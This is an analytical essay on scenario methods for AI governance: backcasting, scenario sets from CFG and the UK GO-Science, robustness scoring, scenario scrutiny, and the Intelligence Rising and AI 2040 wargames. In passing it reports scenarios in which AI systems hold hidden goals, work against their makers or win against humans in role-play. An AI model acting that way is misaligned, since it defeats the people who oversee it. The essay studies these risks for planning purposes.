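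Writing forwards and writing backwards sometimes led to contradictory results. In the forward version of Economy First, the water law succeeds in part of Europe, but in the backward version compliance remains very far away. Kok and colleagues thought they would need another workshop to resolve this. The contradiction may arise because someone writing forwards can mention a law's success in passing, whereas someone working backwards has to find the steps that produced it.

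### How each direction goes wrong

Forward writing drifts towards the default outcome because the writer chooses the most believable event at every step. In the August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders are behind in the race and have good reason to want an arms control treaty. American officials, just as believably, prefer to extend their lead, so the overtures come to nothing and the story moves a little closer to disaster.

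This can mislead readers about the odds. Suppose a story contains five moments when leaders could slow down, and each time there is a 40 per cent chance that they will, regardless of what happened before. A careful writer has them press on every time because that is always the likelier choice. This is the most likely single sequence, but its probability is only 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If one slowdown is enough to prevent disaster, disaster is unlikely even though the most believable story ends in it. If all five are necessary, the chance of preventing disaster is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, and the story's ending reflects the likely outcome. A writer who follows only the likeliest branch will not find out whether one slowdown is enough or all five are necessary.

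A forward story may also never arrive, which is what happened to Kokotajlo's in 2021.

A scenario written backwards always includes the goal, but the years before it can be filled with conditions that nobody has any reason to bring about. A writer can easily put "the two governments come to trust each other" beside 2028 and move back to 2027 without explaining why they would. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* describes a related problem in its abstract, that backcasting is often only weakly linked to present policy-making. A shared goal does not fix this by itself. Philip Vergragt, a Dutch researcher who helped to run backcasting projects, concluded that organisers also have to understand what the participants want and why they came.

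The conditions may also be less necessary than they look. Someone working backwards from data centre inspections might conclude that inspectors must have a right to enter, although part of the inspection could be done from outside using satellites and power records.

### Joining the two

The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson, whose work Quist also describes, start with a forecast and backcast from the goal only if present trends do not lead there. The planner then uses ordinary forecasting models to check what the proposed steps would do. For a path through advanced AI, this check has to cover motives as well as quantities. The writer works through the list of conditions from the present onwards and asks at each step whether the people involved would go along with it. If they would not, the writer can change the step, give them a reason to agree, or admit that the path depends on luck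 at that point. The AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny applies a similar check to finished proposals.

As a small example, suppose the endpoint is that the United States and China can check each other's largest data centres for forbidden training runs. The dates and reactions below are invented, apart from the two years for building equipment, which is the slower of Alexander's estimates. Working backwards gives:

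- **January 2030:** Inspectors from each country can check the other's data centres.
- **January 2029:** Engineers have finished equipment that can detect a forbidden training run without revealing the model or the customers' data, and both governments have agreed to let it in. Installing it everywhere takes a year.
- **January 2027:** The engineers start work, because they need two years.
- **Late 2026:** Somebody decides to pay them.

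The decision this year is therefore to fund a prototype and find a data centre to test it in. Either government could do this alone, without waiting for the agreement that the decision is meant to make possible.

If we work forwards again, the American AI companies would probably be the first to resist, because a test would interrupt paid work and bring outsiders close to their most valuable secrets. An official could avoid this by testing the equipment in a small government data centre, though the results would then be less convincing as evidence about the huge private ones.

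Security agencies would come next. A device that can observe a data centre might also be able to spy on it, and Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept a sealed box from America. Engineers from both countries would have to be able to examine the design, a condition missing from the backward list. It belongs at the beginning, because making a secret design acceptable in 2029 could mean starting again. However, anyone planning to cheat could study an open design too.

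The hardest resistance comes when the governments have to agree. On the backward list this is half a line beside January 2029, but whichever country is ahead has an obvious reason to refuse, as the Americans do in *AI 2027*. The writer could have the lead shrink until neither side expects to win, or have the leader discover that its own AI is dangerous. The second may not be enough. In October 2027 of the story, a leaked memo suggests that the leading American AI is working against its makers, and officials still hesitate to slow down because China is two months behind. (Kokotajlo and colleagues then wrote one ending for each choice.)

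So the example has a gap in 2028 that engineering cannot close. Paying for the prototype in 2026 still makes sense, because without it the two governments would have nothing to install if they both became willing by 2029.

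## Sets of scenarios: preparing for more than one future

The timetable for inspecting data centres in 2030 depends on several guesses. If somebody builds superintelligence in 2028, the inspectors will arrive too late. If AI progress stalls, governments may lose interest in an agreement, and if developers learn to train powerful models across thousands of small sites, the inspection equipment will be in the wrong buildings. Anyone who writes a single path has to assume one answer to each of these questions. This also applies to Plan A, one of five plans in *AI 2040*.

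Nobody can reliably settle questions about AI's future in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, cites two surveys of AI experts taken a year apart. Between the surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records debated existential risks for months, but their views on the risk from AI did not converge.

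Preparing for the most likely future can also go badly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms, and the UK's preparations had not allowed for that.

### From parameters to scenarios

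A planner can generate a set of scenarios by varying the strategic parameters. The economist Anton Korinek varied only the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), setting it at about five years away, about twenty, or too far off to disturb business as usual. The AI company Anthropic has used three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Convergence combines these two parameters into a grid of nine scenarios. The combinations matter because a parameter's effect can depend on the others. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive later, but if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival might be better because the benefits would come sooner.

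Grids get out of hand quickly, and morphological analysis is a way of managing them. The planner lists the parameters, gives each a few values, forms every combination, removes the inconsistent ones and picks a contrasting handful from the rest. Suppose there are six parameters with three values each:

- **Speed of AI progress:** slow, steady or explosive
- **Leading developers:** one, a few or many
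- **Difficulty of making AI safe:** low, medium or high
- **Access to the best models:** secret, sold as a service or free to download
- **US–China relations:** cooperative, wary or hostile
- **AI accidents so far:** none, minor or serious

These six parameters, with three values each, give 3^6 = 729 combinations. A single leading developer is hard to reconcile with the best models being free to download, because anyone could then catch up. Those two values occur together in 3^4 = 81 combinations, since the other four parameters can take any value. Ruling them out leaves 648. Ruling out a second pair removes up to 81 more. If that pair involves two other parameters, nine of its 81 combinations have already been removed, so 576 remain.

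The planner can check pairs of values instead of reading all 729 combinations. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so there are only 135 to check. This reduces the work more as the problem grows. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 parameters with three or four values each, which have 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs of values. But checking pairs can miss a contradiction that appears only when three values meet, and someone still has to judge which pairs are impossible. Kilian and colleagues built their scenarios from experts' ratings of how likely and how serious each value was. Convergence objects that such scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. This is a problem for a method that planners adopt because experts disagree.

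### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think-tank, published its set of scenarios in July 2025. It started with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed important for policy and mostly independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on what AI can do.

Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question. Can AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps? Can AI make AI research at least three times faster? Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse? Does anyone know how to align AI that humans can no longer check? Is the United States less than a year ahead of China? Is one developer at least a year ahead of everyone else? Can the public download a very large model? Have the US and Chinese governments each launched a huge AI project to beat the other? Have at least 20 countries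 and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement to restrict dangerous development?

Nine such questions give 512 combinations. CFG published four rules for excluding some of them, which would leave 210 if applied strictly. Only one concerns a contradiction. Under that rule, a developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development. But on CFG's definitions both can be true if the developer is Chinese, so the rule also removes futures in which China is well ahead.

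The other rules are judgements about what is plausible or useful. CFG excluded an arms race without automated AI research, although governments could start one merely because they expected AI to become decisive. It also excluded scenarios in which powerful models can be downloaded but are not misused on a large scale, while admitting that this was not because such scenarios were unlikely. Testing a ban on downloadable models against CFG's set might therefore make the ban look better than it is.

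CFG grouped what remained and drafted the stories year by year. In the summer of 2024 it invited experts from universities, civil society and government, but excluded people working directly in industry. The experts received a draft in September, discussed it in November and sent further comments until April 2025. CFG counts 20 experts, though its list has 18 names, two of them from the AI Futures Project. The draft had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After experts commented that states might compete more cautiously for years, CFG wrote a separate ending for each outcome.

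CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau:** AI hits technical limits. In *A Bright Winter* investment collapses but useful tools spread, while in *Decentralised Mayhem* criminals exploit downloadable models.
- **Big AI:** A few companies dominate. *The Agent Economy* has growth driven by digital workers, and *Silicon Blackmail* has companies that even governments cannot challenge.
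- **Diplomacy:** A major incident slows development. Progress then continues under control in *Licensed Utopia*, or competition revives in *Unstable Pause*.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete. *Hot War* includes an invasion of Taiwan, and *Multipolar World* a long rivalry without direct conflict.
- **Take-off:** AI fully automates AI research, followed by *The Cognitive Revolution* or *Loss of Control*.

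The ending can depend on a single event. In Plateau, the leading company commits in 2027 to a training run five times larger than any before it. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash and the slower pace gives people time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for download, and by December a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. Criminals then attack retailers and local governments. Better cyber defences help in both endings, but a law against publishing large models matters mostly in the second. CFG gives no probabilities for any of these events.

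### Five worlds for the British government

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, published its current set on 15 June 2026. Its first set dates from 2023, when officials wrote it quickly for an international AI safety summit. They took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, cut these to 13 by checking them for consistency, and had experts vote for the final five. The new set has six uncertainties because GO-Science separated job losses from how widely people use AI. It scores each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the lowest and highest plausible outcomes for 2030:

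| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The most telling change is to the slowest scenario. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which contains the 2023 set, it was called "AI Disappoints". Its replacement, Slow Burn, also scores 1 for capability, but in it AI writes nearly all code. Take-Off merges two older scenarios. Its AI systems have hidden goals, so it scores 1 for security, compared with 4 for the closest older scenario. Augmented Growth is new, and was added to give a better balance of risks and opportunities, because the 2023 set had deliberately avoided favourable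 futures.

In the table, the only scenario with explosive progress also has the worst security, so an official cannot use the set to separate the effects of very fast progress from those of badly aligned AI. Adding a scenario with a capability score of 5 and a security score of 4 would help, even if it seemed less likely.

Both sets leave out action by the UK government, so officials can use them to test a policy, but they do not show a path to safety. The 2023 report called it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Even in Augmented Growth, the safest of the five scenarios, countries cannot confirm that others are keeping to the shared standards, and GO-Science warns that security may not last into the 2030s. Officials who want a path have to choose a better future and work backwards from it, which GO-Science recommends as a separate exercise.

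Departments can also use only some of the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care used the three with more capable AI because it wanted to know how the health service should deploy such systems. That is reasonable for its question, but a hospital plan that relies on capable AI to replace staff most needs testing in Slow Burn, which the department left out.

### Scoring a strategy

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on inspection equipment, on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, or on half of each. Inspections would be most valuable in Augmented Growth, where countries have standards but cannot check compliance. In Open Frontier there are many developers to inspect, and in Take-Off the rivals have agreed on nothing that needs inspecting. The scores below, out of ten, are invented:

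| Strategy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Cyber defences | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Half of each | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Splitting the money is never the best choice, but it always scores within two points of it. Spending everything on defences can fall five points short, and spending everything on inspections can fall seven short. A strategy that does acceptably across the whole set is robust, and planners often measure robustness by the largest shortfall, or regret. Other measures can rank the strategies differently. A government that cared only about its worst possible score would choose defences, which never score below 4.

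Assigning probabilities to the futures could change the answer again. If the other four futures are equally likely, inspections have the highest expected score once Augmented Growth is more than about 56 per cent likely. The government can therefore decide without a precise forecast, as long as it knows whether anyone can defend a figure above 56 per cent. If nobody can, splitting the money looks sensible.

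Mengesha and colleagues tried this kind of scoring on real government capabilities. For each of four dangers (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) they varied three yes-or-no features to get eight types of scenario. They then asked whether each capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But they judged that mobilising institutions would stop the crisis outright in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system already in use.

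The researchers treat these rankings as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice. Their results also give a reason not to fund only the top-ranked capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so a government with only the top three would still fail.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable sign of which future is arriving. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming AGI is far off if AI either completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first signpost may already be close. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time. GO-Science cites METR measurements in which this length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours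 in February 2026, with early signs of models completing tasks that last weeks. This is evidence against CFG's Plateau scenario, in which progress flattens during 2026, although coding agents do well in that scenario too.

A good signpost is much more likely to appear in one future than in another. AI writing nearly all code is a poor signpost, because it happens in both of GO-Science's slow scenarios as well as the faster ones. AI that keeps learning after its release, or handles open-ended work without help, would be a better one, because the slow scenarios largely rule these out. The share of AI research that AI performs may be better still, but companies can measure it more easily than outsiders can, and Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share the figures.

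The signpost also has to appear early enough. If inspection equipment takes 24 months to build and the signpost appears 18 months before the equipment is needed, a government that waits for the signpost will be six months late. To be on time, it would have to start on the slowest parts before the signpost appears. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, governments could not use most capabilities in time without preparing them in advance.

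### If the real future is not in the set

Five or ten scenarios are a tiny sample of what could happen, and the people who choose them share blind spots. American emergency planners used 15 scenarios to decide what capabilities the country needed. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A government could do well in every scenario in such a set and still be unprepared for the crisis that happens.

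Planners who work under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the range of outcomes, reply that the set must include the conditions that would make the plan fail, but need not include the real future. In robust decision making, analysts test a proposed plan against many combinations of conditions, often by computer. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They might find that the inspection plan fails whenever developers can train dangerous models on small clusters of chips, whatever happens to jobs or diplomacy. That finding is useful even if none of the tested combinations comes true in full.

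Adaptive pathways deal with what the tests miss. Planners choose a first step, write down the conditions under which it would stop working, and keep later steps available. Mengesha and colleagues mention Dutch flood protection as an example of planning by monitoring and adapting. An AI version might begin by requiring companies to report large training runs, add inspections if a treaty becomes possible, and switch to tracking individual chips if training moves to small sites.

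Neither method helps with a parameter that nobody thought to include, except by leaving some money and authority uncommitted. Adapting also takes time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. And some steps cannot be undone. Once a company has published a powerful model for anyone to download, it cannot retrieve the copies in response to a later signpost.

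## Testing a draft: scenario scrutiny and role-play exercises

Testing a plan against several futures only makes sense if it works in at least one of them. For many proposals, nobody has written down how they would succeed even in a favourable future. In 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced a test for this called scenario scrutiny, in which a proposal's author tries to write a plausible, detailed scenario where the proposal makes the world better. Role-play exercises serve a similar purpose in a group, with each person making the decisions for one government or company.

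### How scenario scrutiny works

The author writes the story forwards, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium". The world is in equilibrium when every government, company and other actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing.

Suppose a scenario includes a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs, and one country could easily hide a larger run in a military data centre. The author must either include a hidden run or explain why the country holds back. Perhaps its leaders never thought of it or could not agree among themselves, as happens in real governments.

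Once the scenario is written, readers can ask what would happen if its assumptions were wrong. What if making AI safe is much harder than the author expects? What if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if AI arrives later, and China has had time to make its own chips?

The AI Futures Project compares writing a scenario to planning an invasion. If a general proposes only to land everyone on the coast and drive to the capital, colleagues have little to criticise. They can criticise much more if the general specifies which army will take which beach, by what date, and where it will dig in against the counterattack.

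### Six faults it can expose

The project lists six faults that writing a scenario can reveal, with deliberately simple examples. One is that a proposal may be little more than an appeal to values that nobody opposes. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may not have decided which countries would take part or who would settle their disagreements. The project's point is that writing a scenario would force the author to fill in such details, not that all such proposals are empty.

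Another fault is a bad analogy with earlier machines, which destroyed some jobs and created others, so governments could retrain the people who lost out. If AI can do all office work, the people it displaces might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human. A scenario has to cover whether there are enough such jobs, and how long they last once AI researchers start working on robots. The project concludes that retraining is a bad answer to AGI, but could be a good one if progress stalls well short of AGI.

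A proposal can also stop just before its most important consequences. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the United States would do next if China were a year behind and racing to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China access, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. These choices lead to very different worlds, and a strategist who only proposes to "win the race" hasn't said which one they want.

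Many proposals also ignore incentives. An author who proposes an international agreement on AI safety may forget that its members were racing before they signed and will probably look for ways out of it. The question about equilibrium is mainly meant to catch this fault.

Parts of a plan may be inconsistent with one another, or with what the author predicts elsewhere. The project's example comes from its own draft of Plan A.

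Finally, a proposal may miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has an AI it cannot trust and a Chinese rival close behind. If the company carries on, it may lose control of the AI, and if it shuts the AI down, it will lose its lead. A 2026 law making developers pay for the harm their systems cause might have prevented some risky product releases, but it would do little to help at this point.

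Supporters of the law could reply that it deals with a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it is a useful part of a larger package. The project accepts both replies and says that scrutiny works best on "grand plan" proposals. For a smaller policy, it suggests that the author add the policy to their default picture of the future and see what changes. If the outcome stays the same, they can look for a scenario where the policy matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the story to reach it. This version is probably more useful to legislators, who rarely vote on grand plans.

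### The equipment that did not exist

A draft of Plan A had the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. Its authors then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. On the draft's timeline, the two governments would have signed a deal that neither could check.

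They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story rather than delay or weaken the agreement. A later agreement might have come after the milestone it was meant to precede, and each side would have had more reason to break a weaker one. The name comes from the 2020 American programme that paid for factories to make COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. The verification programme would likewise pay for equipment before there was a treaty to verify. According to the AI Futures Project, this discovery also changed what its members wanted governments to do first.

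The conflict between an early pause and strict verification appears only when somebody has to give each of them a date. An essay could easily have hidden it by recommending the pause on one page and the verification on another, where both would look sensible.

The change made the story consistent, but the equipment still has to be built. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the finished plan calls for declarations and modifications covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, while the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many essential systems do not yet exist. The project has since listed verification among the areas where it most wants further research, in *Additional research for Plan A*.

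Friedman also argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but not why it would keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. The equilibrium question therefore also applies to the years after the signing. A writer who asks it only about the year of the treaty could easily miss the moment when one side no longer benefits from staying in.

### Intelligence Rising

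A person writing a scenario alone has to decide what everybody does, including people whose motives they may not understand. In a role-play exercise, somebody else can make a rival's decisions and look for ways to ruin the plan. The AI Futures Project says its own exercises produce stories roughly in equilibrium because each player follows the goals and incentives of one role.

The best-documented exercise on advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of informal role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three organisers noticed over 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

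Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments and one big technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, for which a team chooses two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to use its AI research capacity. The limit makes attention scarce, since a government that uses one action to try to win an election has only one left for everything else.

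Each team chooses its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep its own actions secret. A facilitator works out the results using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research moves up through four levels of capability, the highest being AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

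Several teams often reach the top level on the final turn. Each has to roll separately to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of a safe system (an invented figure), the chance that all three would be safe is 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent.

### What tends to happen in the games

The companies nearly always race when research is public. Their players spend a lot of time telling both governments how important safety is, then leave most of the safety research until the end. Each company usually sides with its own government, although American companies deceive theirs much more often than Chinese companies do. Players steal AI models or research secrets in game after game, and a team that has led for years can find at the end that a rival has a copy of its work.

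In the game, governments mostly react to problems that have already appeared. Some are still working on misinformation and data protection when companies are close to building the most powerful AI. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Chinese action against Taiwan's chip factories slows AI progress but does not stop it.

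The results for international agreements matter most for a path like Plan A. Only a few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly. When one does, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if players have put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheats anyway. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, but keeps advancing it in secret.

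No team has delayed deploying its most powerful AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players did stop development earlier, before reaching the top level, and this often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution is perhaps less realistic. This is a reason for someone drafting a path to put the pause well before the end, when no team is about to win.

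### How much weight the games can bear

The designers built some of these patterns into the rules. They set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments fall behind in it. They also made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, because they wanted players to take fast progress seriously. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than to their original expectations. Asking each team in secret whether it wants to cheat probably also gives some teams the idea. Players have little to gain by waiting on the last turn because the game is about to end, whereas a real company would continue to operate.

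The evidence is also weaker than the figure of 43 games suggests. The three organisers helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they regularly compared notes. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, so for many of the rest they relied largely on memory. The study therefore reports most results as "often" or "usually" rather than as counts.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. Suppose players had the option to delay deployment in 40 independent games and nobody took it. One could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of delay was below about 7 per cent. But that rate would apply to people playing a game, who would not be harmed by deploying an unsafe system. The rate might be very different among people who expected to die if they were wrong.

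The players knew more about AI than most people. At least 39 of the 43 games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, which makes the players' moves more realistic. But the players were not much like the leaders they played. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were entirely online. Players tended to portray the Chinese government as steady and careful about safety, but most of them came from Europe and North America, so this may reflect how Westerners imagine China more than how its government would act. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. That weakens the evidence for another pattern in the games, that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often disrupts agreements.

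The games are much better at showing that something can go wrong than how often it will. If a team finds a way round an agreement in a single game, the agreement has a loophole that needs closing, however unusual that game was. To find out whether closing it helps, organisers would need to run the same scenario many times with and without the change and compare the results, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not set out to do.

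### Other exercises

Variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise come a little closer to such a comparison. One player has described two sessions. In the first, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, the other players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily.

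The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China had almost nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not want a deal. The two sessions suggest that a path which begins with an American proposal may not work if China has to make the proposal instead. However, two sessions are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

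The research institute RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Players take the roles of members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. They face a crisis caused by advanced AI, discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people a session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a "robot insurgency". Because all the players sit on the same committee, this format is better for testing how one government reaches a decision than how its rivals would respond.

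Campaigners have also used role-play to test their own strategies. The *AGI × Animals Wargame* brought 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement to Warsaw in September 2025 to see whether their methods would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. Mostly they did not, because moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply kept pushing animal welfare aside, and mass campaigning struggled against political crackdowns. The organisers had chosen a stressful future, so the result does not mean the movement will fail, but it does show that its usual methods depend on governments that tolerate protest.

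### When a plan passes

The AI Futures Project says that a plausible success story does not by itself make a policy good. It compares the story to the blueprint, cost estimate and structural calculations that a builder submits when bidding for a contract. The client should insist on seeing them, but should not hire every builder who submits them. Two rival plans may both have plausible success stories even if one has a 5 per cent chance of working and the other has a 50 per cent chance.

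Failing the test is not conclusive either. The project calls failure "a big red flag", which seems about right, because an author may fail to write the story only because they know too little about chip factories or Chinese politics. Somebody better informed should try writing it before anyone abandons the plan.

The project also admits that scenarios have drawbacks as a way of presenting policy. They take longer to read than a list of principles. A story follows one course of events, so it cannot easily convey that something has a 38 per cent chance of happening, and readers may spend their time arguing about unimportant details. Writing something concrete can make authors more confident even if they skipped the parts they did not understand, and vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are. The project's remedies are footnotes, short summaries, outside reviewers and more than one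 scenario.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that leaders do not reliably follow their countries' interests. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television over AI, neither country's interests would change, but the reader was sure that American policy would. The project replied that it does not believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question of equilibrium as a "sanity check". If a plan works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but the author can still defend it by arguing that the leader in question probably will do so.

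That is a fair answer for plans that need a leader to be unusually generous or foolish, but it does not help with a plan that needs every leader to be sensible. A treaty that benefits both sides would pass the check, yet one angry president could still end it. So authors should also ask what would happen to the plan if somebody important made a bad decision, and how quickly the others could recover.

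Another reader complained that scenario writers assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to act. A sentence such as "the government pauses the project" leaves out who gives the order and who could overrule it. Intelligence Rising partly addresses this problem. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. A writer working alone can do something similar by naming the official who signs each order and the people who could block it.

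It would help if officials with the real authority took part, because they would know its limits, but they are busy. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed running simulations for groups that work on AI risk, it warned that they would take time and that leaders would be difficult to bring together, even though those leaders already cared about the subject.

Authors also have a motive to go easy on themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that scenario scrutiny is so rare because testing your own policy may turn up something embarrassing, and testing a rival's is a lot of work for little reward. It says it therefore began with its own plan, Plan A, even though this invited criticism. It asks critics to compare the plan with the best existing alternatives and not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy".

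Publishing the plan lets other people look for faults, but the same group chose the policies, wrote the story in which they succeed and decided which events were plausible enough to include. A harder test would give some of that work to opponents. A critic could start from the point in the scenario when the treaty is signed and write the most believable account of its collapse. In a role-play, the group could play the government with the most to gain from cheating, since it knows the plan's weak points best.

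## A full example: AI 2040, Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a recommendation, so it assumes that the United States makes wise choices, but the AI Futures Project aims to be realistic about the consequences, such as how China responds, how much a cheater could hide and how fast the economy grows. Even with those choices, the plan succeeds "imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

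The project published the scenario on 9 July 2026 with more than a dozen supplements. Accounts of it differ on some figures: Alexander's introduction uses the launch version, but Kokotajlo gave other figures in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded on 27 and 28 July.

### The crisis of 2027–2028

The story starts much like *AI 2027*. American companies are close to automating AI research, and new models keep alarming the government. Astral Codex Ten calls these shocks "Mythos moments", after a model from Anthropic. Officials realise they can't control what happens while everyone is racing. But analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. So the president looks for an agreement that would slow both countries.

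In the interview, Kokotajlo ranked five dangers that such an agreement has to deal with. From least to most worrying, they are misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, the loss of nearly all jobs, a world war, the concentration of power in very few hands, and the loss of human control over AI. The plan lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders so that no single company becomes too powerful, even though each of them could make a fatal mistake and lose control of its AI.

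tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, an article on a Croatian news site, reports Kokotajlo's expectation that an American president will at some point panic about AI. That could lead to a deal, or just as easily to a faster race, so the authors have to assume wisdom as well as fear. Kokotajlo's own median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so on his best guess the 2029 agreement would already be late.

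### The agreement of 2029

*AI 2040, Plan A* explains in detail why China would accept. China's leaders share the American worries about social disruption and existential risk, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. America also has far more compute in 2029, which would widen its lead, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If China had caught up by then, it would have less reason to sign.

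The same reasoning makes the deal awkward for the United States, which has to give up its lead. It has reason to do that only if its leaders believe that winning the race would leave them with an AI nobody can control, or with a few people in control of everything. A president who doubted both would probably refuse. *AI 2040, Plan A* also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, whose power the deal would limit. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

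Plan A mostly leaves this objection unanswered, because it assumes American cooperation from the start. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his goal was careful analysis and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the scenario therefore offers no evidence that a president could overcome the companies' resistance. Its case for China's agreement is stronger, since it at least had to give China a motive.

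Some critics reject the whole idea of such a treaty. One reader responding to Forethought thought that anybody who believed in it must be ignorant of the long history of failed international coordination. Another answered that coordination can work for a while even if it later breaks down, and that Plan A allows for this. The second reader has a point, since much of the plan is about what happens if the deal collapses.

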